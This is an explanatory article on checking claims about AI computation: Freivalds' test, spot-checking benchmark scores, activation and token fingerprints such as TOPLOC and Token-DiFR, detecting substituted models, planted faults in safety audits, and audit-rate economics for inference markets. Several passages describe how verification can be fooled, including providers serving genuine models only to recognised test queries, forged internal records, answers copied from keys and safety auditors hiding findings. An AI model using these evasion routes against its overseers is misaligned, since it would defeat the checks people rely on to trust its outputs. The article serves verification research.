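Matrix multiplication can be checked with much less computation than repeating it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in the 1970s. Suppose a claimant says that multiplying two n-by-n matrices, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is correct, both calculations give the same list. The check takes about 3n² multiplications of single numbers, compared with n³ for repeating the full calculation.

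For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimant reports 51 instead of 50. The checker could pick any of four lists.

| r | A times (B times r) | False C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
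| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

Any wrong product fails the test for at least half of the possible lists, so ten random lists would all miss the error at most once in 1,024 times. The claimant has to commit to C before seeing the lists. For two-by-two matrices the test saves no work, since one list takes 12 multiplications and the full product takes eight. With n = 40,000, the full product takes 64 trillion multiplications and ten lists take 48 billion, about 1,300 times fewer.

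Passing this test shows that C is the product of A and B, but not where A and B came from. A company could take them from a small model, random numbers or a different question, and C would still pass the test. To connect the product to a particular model, the checker needs to compare A with weights the company committed to earlier. To connect it to a particular answer, the checker needs all the multiplications in the run and has to confirm that the output of each leads to the input of the next.

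In principle, someone with access to the weights could check a whole run by applying Freivalds' test to the large matrix products and repeating the smaller steps between them. The claimant would have to hand over all the intermediate results, and the checker would have to allow for rounding, because models mostly use approximate arithmetic. Someone who sees only the final answers can't run this check.

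### Answers that carry their own evidence

Some answers come with a certificate, extra information that makes them easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A mathematical proof written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, is also a certificate. An AI system might need weeks to find the proof, while the program can often check it in minutes. Someone still has to read the theorem to confirm it is the one they wanted proved.

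Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics*, a paper for a 2026 congress on mathematical software, discusses certificates for AI systems that may make mistakes. Kaltofen uses "proof-of-work" to mean evidence that an answer is correct. The main example is the determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries of an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations by the usual methods. The solver states the determinant, and the checker replies with a random prime number. Both then work only with remainders after dividing by that prime. The solver sends two polynomials derived from the matrix, receives another random number, and has to solve a system of equations that depends on that number. The checker confirms the solution by multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, then compares the solution with the polynomials and the stated determinant.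 The check takes on the order of n² operations, apart from factors that grow slowly with n.

The order matters because a solver that received the random numbers first could prepare a false determinant to fit them. Kaltofen suggests that an AI solver could send each part of its answer to an online service, which records the time and then returns random bits. The checker can confirm the order from the recorded times without taking part in the exchange.

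A certificate does not show who found the answer. If a company publishes a correct proof and credits its model, a human mathematician may still have written it.

### One example, an average, and nothing found

The difference between finding a result and checking it matters most for safety audits, because audits reach different kinds of conclusions. Suppose a tester claims that a prompt breaks a model's safeguards. Finding the prompt may have taken 300 hours, but a checker can enter it into the same version of the model and read the reply in a minute. If the prompt works only one time in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. The tester can pass this check only by supplying a prompt that works, so even the easiest fake takes about as much work as an honest result.

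"This model can solve this problem" is a similar claim if the checker can run the model. The checker needs to run it because a correct solution shows only that someone solved the problem. This check can still be expensive for long tasks. At OWE-Bench's average of $105 per attempt, ten attempts would cost $1,050, but that is much less than repeating a search through 1,000 problems to find the one the model could solve.

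A model's score of 80% is an average, so no single example can prove it, and the company reporting it could show correct answers whether or not the model produced them. But changing a few answers barely changes an average, and Guan and colleagues show that this makes it easier to check. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the oracle is a group of people who graded 10,000 transcripts and passed 86%, but the auditor claims that more than 90% passed. To support the claim, the auditor has to falsify more than 4% of the grades. A checker who regrades 75 random transcripts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false grade.

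Guan and colleagues extend this to computations that combine the judgements in complicated ways. In their experiment, an image classifier stood in for the human judge, and the checker consulted it about 76 times to verify results that depended on up to 67 million judgements. The checker must also be able to reset the claimant to an earlier state, so that it forgets the previous questions. The checker can do this with an AI model running on its own machine, but not with an auditing firm.

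Robustness doesn't help with a claim of absence, such as "we read 10,000 transcripts and found nothing dangerous". One dangerous transcript makes the claim false, and the auditor can hide it by falsifying one grade. The same sample of 75 would include that transcript less than 1% of the time.

Auditors often hand over no transcripts. The claim "We searched for dangerous behaviour and found none" takes seconds to write, contains nothing to check, and is what the client hopes to hear. Auditors have to show evidence only when they claim to have found a fault.

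A regulator couldn't correct this by requiring auditors to attach a solved hash puzzle costing $1,361, because the puzzle would add the same cost to honest and invented reports, as it does with leaderboard entries. The solution proves that someone used electricity to compute hashes, and a GPU computing hashes isn't doing the search that the audit requires.

A puzzle based on matrix multiplication looks more promising, because the multiplications could come from the search. Tom's Hardware reports that Together AI's service already produces mining proofs from customers' requests. But an auditor could produce equally valid proofs from random matrices, and even a proof from a real search wouldn't show which prompts the auditor tried or whether anyone read the replies.

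### Planted faults

A checker can hide known faults in material to test whether somebody searched it. For example, a regulator could secretly add 20 transcripts of known dangerous behaviour to the pile an auditor is supposed to read. An auditor who reads nothing will report none of them. One who reads a random half of the pile will find about ten, and has about a one in 5,000 chance of finding 18 or more.

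Now suppose the auditor finds 18 of the 20 planted faults, along with 27 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the auditor has found about 90% of them, so there were about 30 in total and about three remain. This estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample. Finding 18 is consistent with a detection rate from 68% to 99%, so between zero and about 12 real faults could still be hidden.

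Similar tests appear in designs for paid computing. According to Hoffmann, Coinami planned to make about 5% of each DNA task decoys with known answers. In a task of 1,000 fragments, a miner who skipped half would almost certainly skip some of the 50 decoys, but one who skipped 2% would have about a 36% chance of skipping none. Barbaccia and colleagues propose mixing hidden test questions into a machine's normal requests for the same purpose.

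The method works only if the planted faults look like real ones. Hoffmann considers this the main challenge for Coinami, since a miner who could recognise the decoys would do only those. An auditor could likewise learn to recognise the regulator's planted transcripts, or buy the list from someone who knows it. For the same reason, the developer being audited shouldn't plant the faults.

Planted faults also give some protection against an auditor who hides real faults. If the auditor can't tell planted faults from real ones and leaves out half of its findings, it will report about nine of the planted ones. But leaving out only the most damaging finding would barely change the score.

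Even a perfect score covers only the kinds of fault the checker thought to plant. An auditor who finds all 20 planted transcripts of a model helping with cyberattacks may not be able to recognise a transcript in which the model deceives its users. Planting faults in a model is also harder than planting them in a set of transcripts, because the checker would have to train the dangerous behaviour into a copy of the model. A tester who searched that copy well may not have searched the original at all.

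### Claims with and without a cheap check

| Claim | Cheapest known check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This input produces a hash with 40 zeros | One hash | Anything else the claimant did |
| C is the product of A and B | Freivalds' test | Which model or question A and B came from |
| This theorem is true | A proof assistant, if someone supplies a formal proof | Who or what found the proof |
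| This prompt breaks the safeguard | A few attempts on the same version of the model | How many other prompts would work |
| This model can solve this problem | A few runs of the model | How it does on other problems |
| This model scores 80% | No cheap exact check, though repeating a random sample gives an estimate | Small errors in the score |
| Someone trained this model in the stated way | None much cheaper than training it again | |
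| People judged this material carefully | None in general, though judging a sample again can expose widespread errors | Rare mistakes |
| We searched and found nothing | None, though planted faults test the effort | Faults unlike the planted ones, and findings the auditor hid |

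## Checking an evaluation by repeating a small part of it

There is no easy way to check a benchmark score exactly, but a checker who sees a claim of 80% usually needs to know whether the true figure is 70%, not whether it is 80.1%. If the claimant has to commit to an answer for every question before learning which ones the checker will repeat, repeating a few dozen questions out of 1,000 is enough to detect a gap of that size.

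### The procedure

Most ways of cheating in a spot check depend on learning something too early, so the steps have to happen in this order:

1. The host fixes the test, the grader and the rule for accepting a score. The claimant commits to the model's weights and settings.
2. A public random value then supplies the seed, the number from which the software generates the random choices a model makes while writing.
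3. The claimant runs the whole test and commits to the output and score for every item.
4. Once that commitment is on record, a new public random value determines which items the checker will repeat.
5. The claimant reveals all the scores, and the outputs for the chosen items. The checker confirms that the scores average to the claimed figure, runs the model on the chosen items and grades the answers.
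6. The checker compares its results with the committed ones and applies the rule from step 1.

If claimants chose their own seeds, they could run the test 27 times and submit the luckiest run, and every item the checker repeated would still match. An output that the claimant can't or won't reveal has to count as false, or a cheat could withhold the false ones. A withdrawn submission has to count as false too, because a cheat who has a 1% chance of passing and can start again after an unlucky draw has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 tries.

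For their market in AI jobs, Lin and Zhang propose a selection rule that anyone can recompute. It hashes each job's receipt together with the random value, and an auditor repeats the job if the hash is below a threshold.

### How many items to repeat

Suppose the model would actually answer 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly. To report 800, the claimant has to falsify at least 100 records, or 10% of them. Repeating one randomly chosen question therefore has at least a 10% chance of exposing a false record, and the chance that n such questions expose none is at most 0.9^n. For n = 44, this is just under 1%.

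A checker without the records would have to estimate the score from scratch. That takes far more items than checking records, where a single false record is conclusive. A wrong answer is only weak evidence against the claim, because a model that really scores 80% still gets a fifth of the questions wrong. The table shows how many items each method needs if the claimed score is 80% and the checker accepts a 1% chance of error. For the estimate without records, this means a 1% chance of rejecting a true claim and a 1% chance of accepting a false one.

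| True score | Records that must be false | Items to repeat | Items to repeat, chosen only from answers marked correct | Items to estimate the score unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 44 | 35 | About 400 |
| 75% | 5% | 90 | 72 | About 1,500 |
| 78% | 2% | 228 | 182 | About 9,000 |
| 79% | 1% | 459 | 367 | About 35,000 |

Halving the difference doubles the number of repeats needed but quadruples the number of items needed for an unaided estimate. A claimant who wants a higher score has no reason to mark a correct answer wrong, so for the fourth column, all 100 false records are among the 800 marked correct, where they make up 12.5%.

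The last column assumes an unlimited supply of questions. If the claim concerns only a fixed set of 1,000, a checker would never need 9,000, because repeating all 1,000 gives the exact answer. Spot checks save little on very short tests. PaperBench has 20 tasks, so a 10% lie can consist of two false records, and the checker would have to repeat 18 of the 20 tasks for a 99% chance of finding one. The full evaluation costs about $9,500, so those repeats would cost roughly $8,550.

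Small lies also tend to go undetected. Someone who falsifies five of the 1,000 records raises their score by half a percentage point and has about an 80% chance of passing 44 checks. If the top entries on a leaderboard are half a point apart, the checker has to either repeat most of the test or make the penalty large enough to deter a cheat who is unlikely to be caught.

### Sharing the work with the model's owner

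Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) worked out how far this division of labour can go in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. They consider claims about a whole population of inputs, such as every prompt a program could generate, where even the model's owner knows the score only approximately. The checker should accept a claim that is nearly right and reject one that is badly wrong. If it should accept errors of up to one percentage point and reject errors above three, the gap between the two limits, g, is 0.02. For errors in between, the checker may accept or reject the claim.

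The owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the checker on the order of 1/g. For g = 0.02, these are 2,500 and 50, before multiplying by constants that depend on how much error the checker tolerates. The owner needs more because it has to measure the average closely enough to tell the two cases apart, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The checker only has to confirm that the owner's records are true.

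Couteau and colleagues point out that a simple spot check achieves both numbers. The checker names the items, the owner returns the results, and the checker confirms that their average is close to the claim and repeats a few of the items. Their more complex protocol replaces the list of results with a total, and the owner then answers several rounds of questions to support it. This reduces the data sent from on the order of 1/g² bits to roughly 1/g. For right-or-wrong results and a gap g of 0.02, the full list takes only a few hundred bytes, ignoring constant factors, so most evaluators can ignore this saving.

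The lower bounds are more useful because they show that no protocol could need substantially fewer evaluations. The checker needs about 1/g evaluations because a false claim can differ from a true one in only slightly more than a share g of the results. A dishonest owner can send exactly the messages an honest owner would send if the claim were true, so the checker notices only if it evaluates one of the items whose results differ. The two parties together need about 1/g², since otherwise one person could play both roles and estimate the average with fewer samples than is statistically possible. Couteau and colleagues also prove that if both parties evaluate only a small part of the input, an honest owner must sometimes fail, because a random sample can be unrepresentative.

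When humans grade the answers, the owner and the checker may score the same answer differently, so this version of the protocol lets the checker accept scores that differ from its own. If the owner gives an answer 0.8 and the checker gives it 0.7, the checker rejects with a probability of 0.1. Couteau and colleagues write κ for the average disagreement and show that it reduces the usable gap from g to g − 2κ. Suppose the graders disagree completely on 1% of answers and by at most 0.01 on the rest, so that κ is about 0.02. A gap of 0.10 then shrinks to 0.06, and both parties need about 2.8 times as many evaluations. If the graders disagree completely on 5% of answers, no usable gap remains and the protocol gives no guarantee.

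The source of the test items also affects how much work a check takes. When a public program generates them, a random value published after the owner has fixed the model can determine the whole test. The owner then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can each check the results with about 1/g evaluations. When the items have to come from real users, the checker must collect about 1/g² fresh ones itself, although it still runs the model on only about 1/g items. Generated items take less work, but the result applies to real users only if the items resemble what those users send, which the protocol doesn't test.

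The proofs assume that the model stays the same after its owner learns the test, which is why the claimant commits to the weights in step 1.

### Why honest runs differ

Even an honest evaluation often gives different outputs when repeated, so a mismatch does not prove a record false, although the arithmetic so far assumes it does. The most obvious cause is sampling, since most services pick each token partly at random. Sharing the random seed or always taking the most likely token (temperature zero) removes that cause, but neither guarantees identical answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs when run 1,000 times on the same input at temperature zero.

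The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with few digits, so the order of addition affects the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and its software chooses the order based partly on the batch size, which is the number of users' requests it is processing together. Different GPU types also group their additions differently. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and all the text after it may differ.

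Because of these differences, a spot check has to repeat more items. Suppose 2% of an honest claimant's scores change on a repeat. A checker who repeats 44 items and rejects on any mismatch would reject 59% of honest claims. The checker would have to repeat about 140 items and allow up to seven mismatches to keep the chance of rejecting an honest claim, and the chance of accepting a claim of 80% for a model that scores 70%, each below 1%. A cheat who knows that some mismatches are allowed can also hide a few false records among the honest mismatches.

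### Exact replay

One remedy is to reproduce the rounding as well. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs in two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size all stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also gave identical results. The only unpredictable results came from certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

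Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, and recording it adds one whole number per pass through the model. The alternative is to use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. An earlier implementation that Cankaya cites reduced processing speed by about 20%, but the developer DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version.

The checker doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs, and used it to predict the exact output of a model with 4 billion weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) also aims to reproduce the behaviour of a provider's GPU, so that an auditor can repeat the GPU's computations.

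Exact replay is designed for claimants who would exploit any tolerance, such as a country hiding forbidden computation from treaty inspectors. Secretly adding requests to a batch would change its size, which might change the rounding of the declared requests and so reveal the extra ones. But a different batch size doesn't always change the results. In some of Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five gave the same result, and batch size made no difference when a model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

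Providers could also avoid rounding by running models in whole-number arithmetic. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes such a system and suggests that a customer could repeat a random sample of its operations. The paper says this is not yet a security guarantee, because it does not specify a rule for choosing the sample, a commitment to the intermediate results or a model of what a cheat can do.

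### Fingerprints of a model's internal state

If exact replay is impractical, the checker can look for evidence that is less affected by rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because large activations are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. The provider then encodes this record as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations in that layer for the same 32 tokens.

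To check the record, someone with the weights feeds the question and the complete answer into the model and compares the activations. This takes less time than the original run because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write new ones one by one. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. This speedup lowers V somewhat, but V still grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

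TOPLOC rejects a record if, among other conditions, more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 such mismatches. Other models produced at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. But they chose the limits after studying the error statistics from these experiments, so a perfect result on the same data is weak evidence of how often the method would fail on new models or hardware.

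They also list several changes that TOPLOC may miss, including light additional training and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A more serious weakness for evaluations is that the record shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A cheat could copy the correct answers from the key, feed them through the genuine model in one fast pass, and submit valid records. A paid service could likewise write its answers with a small model and run the large one only to produce the records.

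Karvonen and colleagues propose a smaller fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider and the checker use a shared seed to compress the activations into a few random combinations, then measure the distance between their results. On matched hardware, Activation-DiFR needed about half as much data as TOPLOC to detect a model that stored its working memory in 8-bit numbers. When the provider used an A100 and the checker an H200, reaching the same accuracy took 7.25 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 32 with TOPLOC. Activation-DiFR doesn't show who wrote the text either.

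### Comparing tokens with a reference

Token-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, closes that loophole by checking the choice of each token. Models give every possible next token a score. A common way to sample is to add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. If the checker knows the random seed, it can generate the same numbers and see which token should have been chosen.

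For example, suppose a model gives "Paris" a score of 5.0 and "Lyon" 4.2, and the seed adds 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 4.8, so the model should write "Paris". If the provider reports "Lyon", the shortfall is 0.3. Rounding might explain a shortfall of 0.01, but an answer with many larger shortfalls probably wasn't generated with the claimed model and seed. The checker caps each shortfall, so that one extreme value can't dominate, and averages them over many tokens.

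In the experiments, an honest provider and the checker agreed on over 98% of tokens. After 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one with weights compressed to 4 bits. When only the model's working memory was compressed to 8 bits, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A test with one-letter answers would produce too few tokens for this, so the host should ask the model to write out its reasoning.

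Token-DiFR worked less well when the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU. For the largest model tested, with 30 billion weights, the standard version then couldn't reliably detect a slightly raised temperature. Karvonen and colleagues had already removed one honest set-up for that model from the comparison because its ordinary differences were as large as those caused by 8-bit memory, so an honest provider using that set-up might well fail the check. They suggest that the user decide in advance how large a deviation is acceptable, for example by deliberately introducing a small error and measuring its effect.

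Token-DiFR resisted an attack that defeated a simpler test based on the average probability of the chosen tokens. A provider running a compressed model could adjust the sampling temperature until this average looked right, and the simpler test then did little better than guessing. The average is easy to match because many different texts share it. Token-DiFR is harder to fool because the seed leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens.

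| Check | What the checker needs | Reported result | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay, as in Cankaya | Weights, software versions and batch sizes, plus the same type of GPU or a program that imitates it | Identical bits, except with a few routines | Extra work that leaves the rounding unchanged |
| TOPLOC | Weights and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | No errors in its own tests | Text the model didn't write |
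| Activation-DiFR | Weights and, on matched hardware, under one byte per token | Detects 4-bit compression from two tokens | Text the model didn't write |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed and sampling method | Detects 4-bit compression within 300 tokens | Small changes when hardware differs |

For an evaluation, Token-DiFR is the best of the four to start with if the seeds are available, because only it catches copied answers without requiring a record of every batch. Repeating 44 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 88,000 tokens in total, would cost well under a dollar at the few dollars per million tokens mentioned by Karvonen and colleagues. They haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve.

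Newer designs try to stop cheats from inventing the internal record. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to its activations, then checks whether they fit together along randomly chosen paths through the model. In the paper's experiments, a substitute model's genuine activations failed this check. The paper also considers a cheat who gets the answer from a cheaper model, then uses the expensive model's weights to work backwards to activations that would fit the expensive model.

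### A different model behind the interface

Customers usually see only an interface that takes a question and returns an answer. They have no committed records and often no weights, so they have to judge from the answers alone whether the provider is running the model it advertises.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test for this situation. The checker sends the same short prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and records how often each one-token answer appears. It then sends the prompts to the provider and measures how much the two sets of frequencies differ. If a prompt asks for a random colour, for example, one model might output "blue" 70% of the time and another 40%. The checker accepts the provider's claim if the average difference is below a threshold. The checker can set the threshold by comparing two halves of one model's answers, then comparing answers from different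 models.

Such tests need no cooperation from the provider, but they are less sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method by Zhu and colleagues that compares each answer with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, and report that it couldn't reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original.

Occasional substitution is harder still to detect. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model produced an answer, says that low rates of substitution can't be detected from the visible text alone. If a provider uses the cheap model for 5% of requests, the overall frequencies move only a twentieth of the way towards the cheap model's, and detecting that smaller shift takes roughly 400 times as many samples. If the checker can identify individual substituted answers, as Token-DiFR can when the answers are long enough, about 90 randomly chosen answers give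 a 99% chance of including one. Per-item records give the same advantage in checking a benchmark score.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) points out that a provider that recognises test questions can answer them with the original model and give everyone else a modified one. Karvonen and colleagues note that checks at temperature zero need no shared seed and so work today on any provider of an open model, but that a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only at that setting. Hiding the exact questions may not be enough. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) studies a provider that knows what kind of questions an auditor asks, but not the exact list, and adapts a weaker model to pass as the advertised one.

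A failed test doesn't establish fraud. Karvonen and colleagues cite measurements in which some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. They also mention a fault at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Customers would still want to know about such faults, but a penalty for lying should require more evidence.

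### Agent tasks

Agents are harder to check because one attempt can take hours and the next may end differently. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the configuration, changed between passing, partly passing and failing from one run to the next. They also cite a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, in which the single-run score varied by up to six percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked.

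Suppose an agent passes a task 60% of the time, and its developer reports one pass. Even if the report is honest, a repeat would fail 40% of the time, so one failure is only weak evidence that the report was false. Five failures in a row would happen only 1% of the time. At OWE-Bench's average of $105 per attempt, those five repeats would cost $525 for a single task. A checker who ignored the records and estimated the overall pass rate would need about 400 attempts to distinguish 80% from 70%. That would cost $42,000, about twice as much as the original evaluation.

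*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) argues that, for workflows that combine several unpredictable AI steps, more repeats don't help if the checker sets the wrong threshold for how closely results must match. A checker that demands identical results will reject honest work, however many attempts it examines, while one that accepts anything similar in meaning may accept a cheaper substitute.

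Checking the original attempt is often better than starting another. The grader can be rerun on the saved files, which needs no model and usually takes little time. Sediqin and colleagues found recorded passes that the benchmark's own grader scored at zero when they ran it on the saved output. Rescoring catches invented scores and some grading faults, but not files prepared by hand.

The checker can use the transcript to check which model did the work. Token-DiFR compares a finished text with the tokens the model should have chosen, so in principle it can test the agent's messages and commands while taking the recorded replies from websites and programs as given. This doesn't require a new attempt to follow the same path. The checker would still have to rerun some of the commands, because a cheat could write false replies into the transcript, such as a web page containing the solution. Some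 commands, such as searching a live website, won't give the same reply later. Researchers would need to test this combination of checking tokens and rerunning commands on long agent runs before anyone relied on it.

### The access a checker needs, and what a valid score can hide

The spot check works only if the claimant does not control the repeat. If the checker sends the chosen questions to the claimant's own interface, the claimant knows which questions were chosen and can return the answers it committed to. The checker therefore needs the committed weights on a machine it trusts, along with the grader, the seed, the settings and any software around the model. For a private model, the parties could use a machine that both supervise, or the cryptographic proofs and attested hardware discussed later.

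A repeated run also cannot show when the first one took place. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a design that checks randomly chosen parts of a model's computation, notes that proving a standard replay is not evidence of an earlier run in another number format. Timing matters little for a score, which is equally true whenever the claimant computed it, but it matters more for a claim about what particular chips were doing last month.

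The claimant can also pass every check with a model trained on the test questions, because the model really did produce the answers, its weights match the commitment and the repeated runs give the same results. So can a developer who tries many versions on a public test and reports the best one, since the seed in step 2 only prevents the developer from choosing the luckiest run of one fixed model.

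Only questions that the developer hasn't seen can expose this. After the claimant commits to the weights, the host can write or generate new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 public questions and 68% on 400 new ones. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000, so either the new questions are harder or the model had an advantage on the old ones. To find out which, the host can give both sets to a model that finished training before the public test appeared.

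## Setting audit rates and penalties

Repeating even one long agent task a few times can cost hundreds of dollars. A checker that can't afford to check every claim can audit a random share of them and fine the cheaters it catches enough that cheating loses money on average.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a checker audits a share p of all claims, and each audit exposes a false claim with probability d. The chance of catching a cheat, called q in the original cost comparison, is then p × d. With a gain of G from the false claim and a loss of L if caught, the cheat's average profit is G − pdL. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

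p × d × L ≥ G.

This leaves out the cost of making the fake, which is often close to zero. If cheating on a job saves $1, the checker audits one job in 100, and audits catch 90% of cheats, then L has to be at least $111. With one audit in 1,000, it has to be $1,111. The checker can make up for fewer audits with larger penalties only if claimants have that much to lose. Zhao and colleagues note that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial but would require claimants to deposit an infinite amount.

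### Unpaid earnings as a deposit

The Open Inference Market, Lin and Zhang's proposed market for AI jobs, avoids large deposits by delaying workers' pay. The workers run models for customers on their own GPUs. In the paper's main example, the market holds each job's pay for seven days. After the worker delivers an answer, a public random value determines whether an auditor will repeat the job. A worker caught cheating loses all pay still on hold, and the market bars the account.

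Suppose a worker does n jobs a day and earns r for each. After a week, the market is holding 7nr. Cheating on one job saves at most r, as long as honest work is profitable, so the condition becomes

p × d × 7nr ≥ r.

The payment r cancels out, which leaves pn ≥ 1/(7d), where pn is the number of audits per worker per day. With d = 0.9, pn must be at least 0.16. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, giving about 0.32 audits per worker per day, or about one every three days.

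The market would repeat the same number of jobs per day for a worker who does 200 jobs a day as for one who does 20,000, because the busier worker has 100 times as much pay on hold. It would repeat one in 630 of the slower worker's jobs and one in 63,000 of the busier worker's. A worker who cheated on every job would be caught after 3.5 days on average, having saved at most 3.5 days' pay, and would lose seven days' pay.

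New workers have no pay on hold yet, so the market audits them heavily. At the same safety factor, it replays both of a newcomer's first two jobs, the tenth job with a 22% chance and the hundredth with a 2.2% chance. Newcomers also put down a deposit of 11% of one job's pay, because a 90% chance of losing the pay for a single job doesn't quite outweigh the gain from cheating. Lin and Zhang calculate that a newcomer needs 16 to 26 replays before their held pay reaches its normal level. A cheat who returns under a new name has to go through this again.

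This lets someone with one GPU and no savings join, but the market bears the cost. Someone who opened 1,000 accounts and did two honest jobs on each would be paid for all 2,000 jobs, and the market would have to repeat every one.

### How false accusations limit the scheme

Auditors also make mistakes. The false-flag rate, f, is the probability that an audit flags an honest job. If f is 0.1%, a worker audited 0.32 times a day will wrongly lose a week's pay about once in nine years, an average loss of 0.2% of their income. If f is 1%, this will happen about every ten months and cost them 2.2%.

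A longer holding period doesn't reduce this loss, because holding pay for 14 days halves the number of audits needed but doubles what the worker loses in each mistaken verdict. The share of income lost depends on f/d times the gain from cheating as a fraction of the pay. Lin and Zhang conclude that this ratio alone determines whether any audit rate can both deter cheats and keep honest workers. If workers will tolerate losing 1% of their income and d is 0.9, f can't exceed 0.9%, or 0.45% with the safety factor of two.

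An operator would need about 660 honest jobs with no false flags to be 95% confident that f is below 0.45%. Lin and Zhang sent 16 repeatable requests to a live network, using two models, and each model's outputs matched word for word. They acknowledge that 16 requests are too few to estimate f. Every request also ran on the same listed type of GPU, and mixed hardware causes more honest mismatches, as the tests of comparison methods showed.

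Appeals can improve the ratio. Suppose a second auditor repeats every flagged job, and the worker loses pay only if both auditors flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the false-flag rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while detection falls only from 90% to 81%. But if both auditors use a different GPU from the worker's, they may make the same mistake, so the second should use the same hardware as the worker. The market also has to keep the evidence and freeze the pay until the appeal ends. Lin and Zhang only outline their appeals process, though they would let an auditor abstain when the cause of a mismatch is unclear.

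### Where the model could fail

The Open Inference Market is a simplified model, and no published test shows that its deterrent works. Lin and Zhang present BeeNet, the live network they tested, as an early example of the design. BeeNet holds earnings for seven days and repeats some jobs. Lin and Zhang don't say whether they run the network. They based their description on the operator's documents and could not verify the internal system.

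The assumption that cheating saves less than a job pays may not hold for slow GPUs at BeeNet's prices. A GPU owner earns $0.056 per million tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that electricity costs $0.078 per million tokens for a card that generates 100 tokens a second, so skipping the work would save 1.4 times the pay. The safety factor of two is large enough to cover this. At 1,600 tokens a second, electricity costs only $0.005 per million tokens, so cheating saves very little.

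Even at that speed, a card running all week would have only about $54 on hold. This is enough to deter someone who wants to save electricity, but not someone who could sell a customer's confidential documents or take a bribe to return a false answer. Lin and Zhang acknowledge this problem, and would initially send outside workers only jobs whose owners have agreed to let them read the contents. BeeNet also pays in credits, so the penalty matters only to workers who can use them.

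A worker who plans to quit could exploit slow verdicts. The model assumes that a cheat loses all the pay on hold when they cheat. If the verdict takes four days and the worker has stopped working, the market will already have released four of the seven days' pay. The average penalty then falls to 86% of the job's pay, even with the safety factor, so a cheat who saved the job's full pay by cheating would profit. The market could prevent this by freezing a worker's pay as soon as the random value selects one of their jobs.

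Taking the full deposit also matters, because a partial penalty leaves an operator with less to lose the next time. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study AI services that take only part of the deposit in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Suppose an operator deposits $1,000, the service audits 1% of answers, and each detected cheat costs 20% of the remaining deposit. The average penalty is $2 per false answer, just enough to deter an operator who saves $2 by cheating. After one detection, the deposit falls to $800 and the average penalty to $1.60, so cheating to save $2 becomes profitable.

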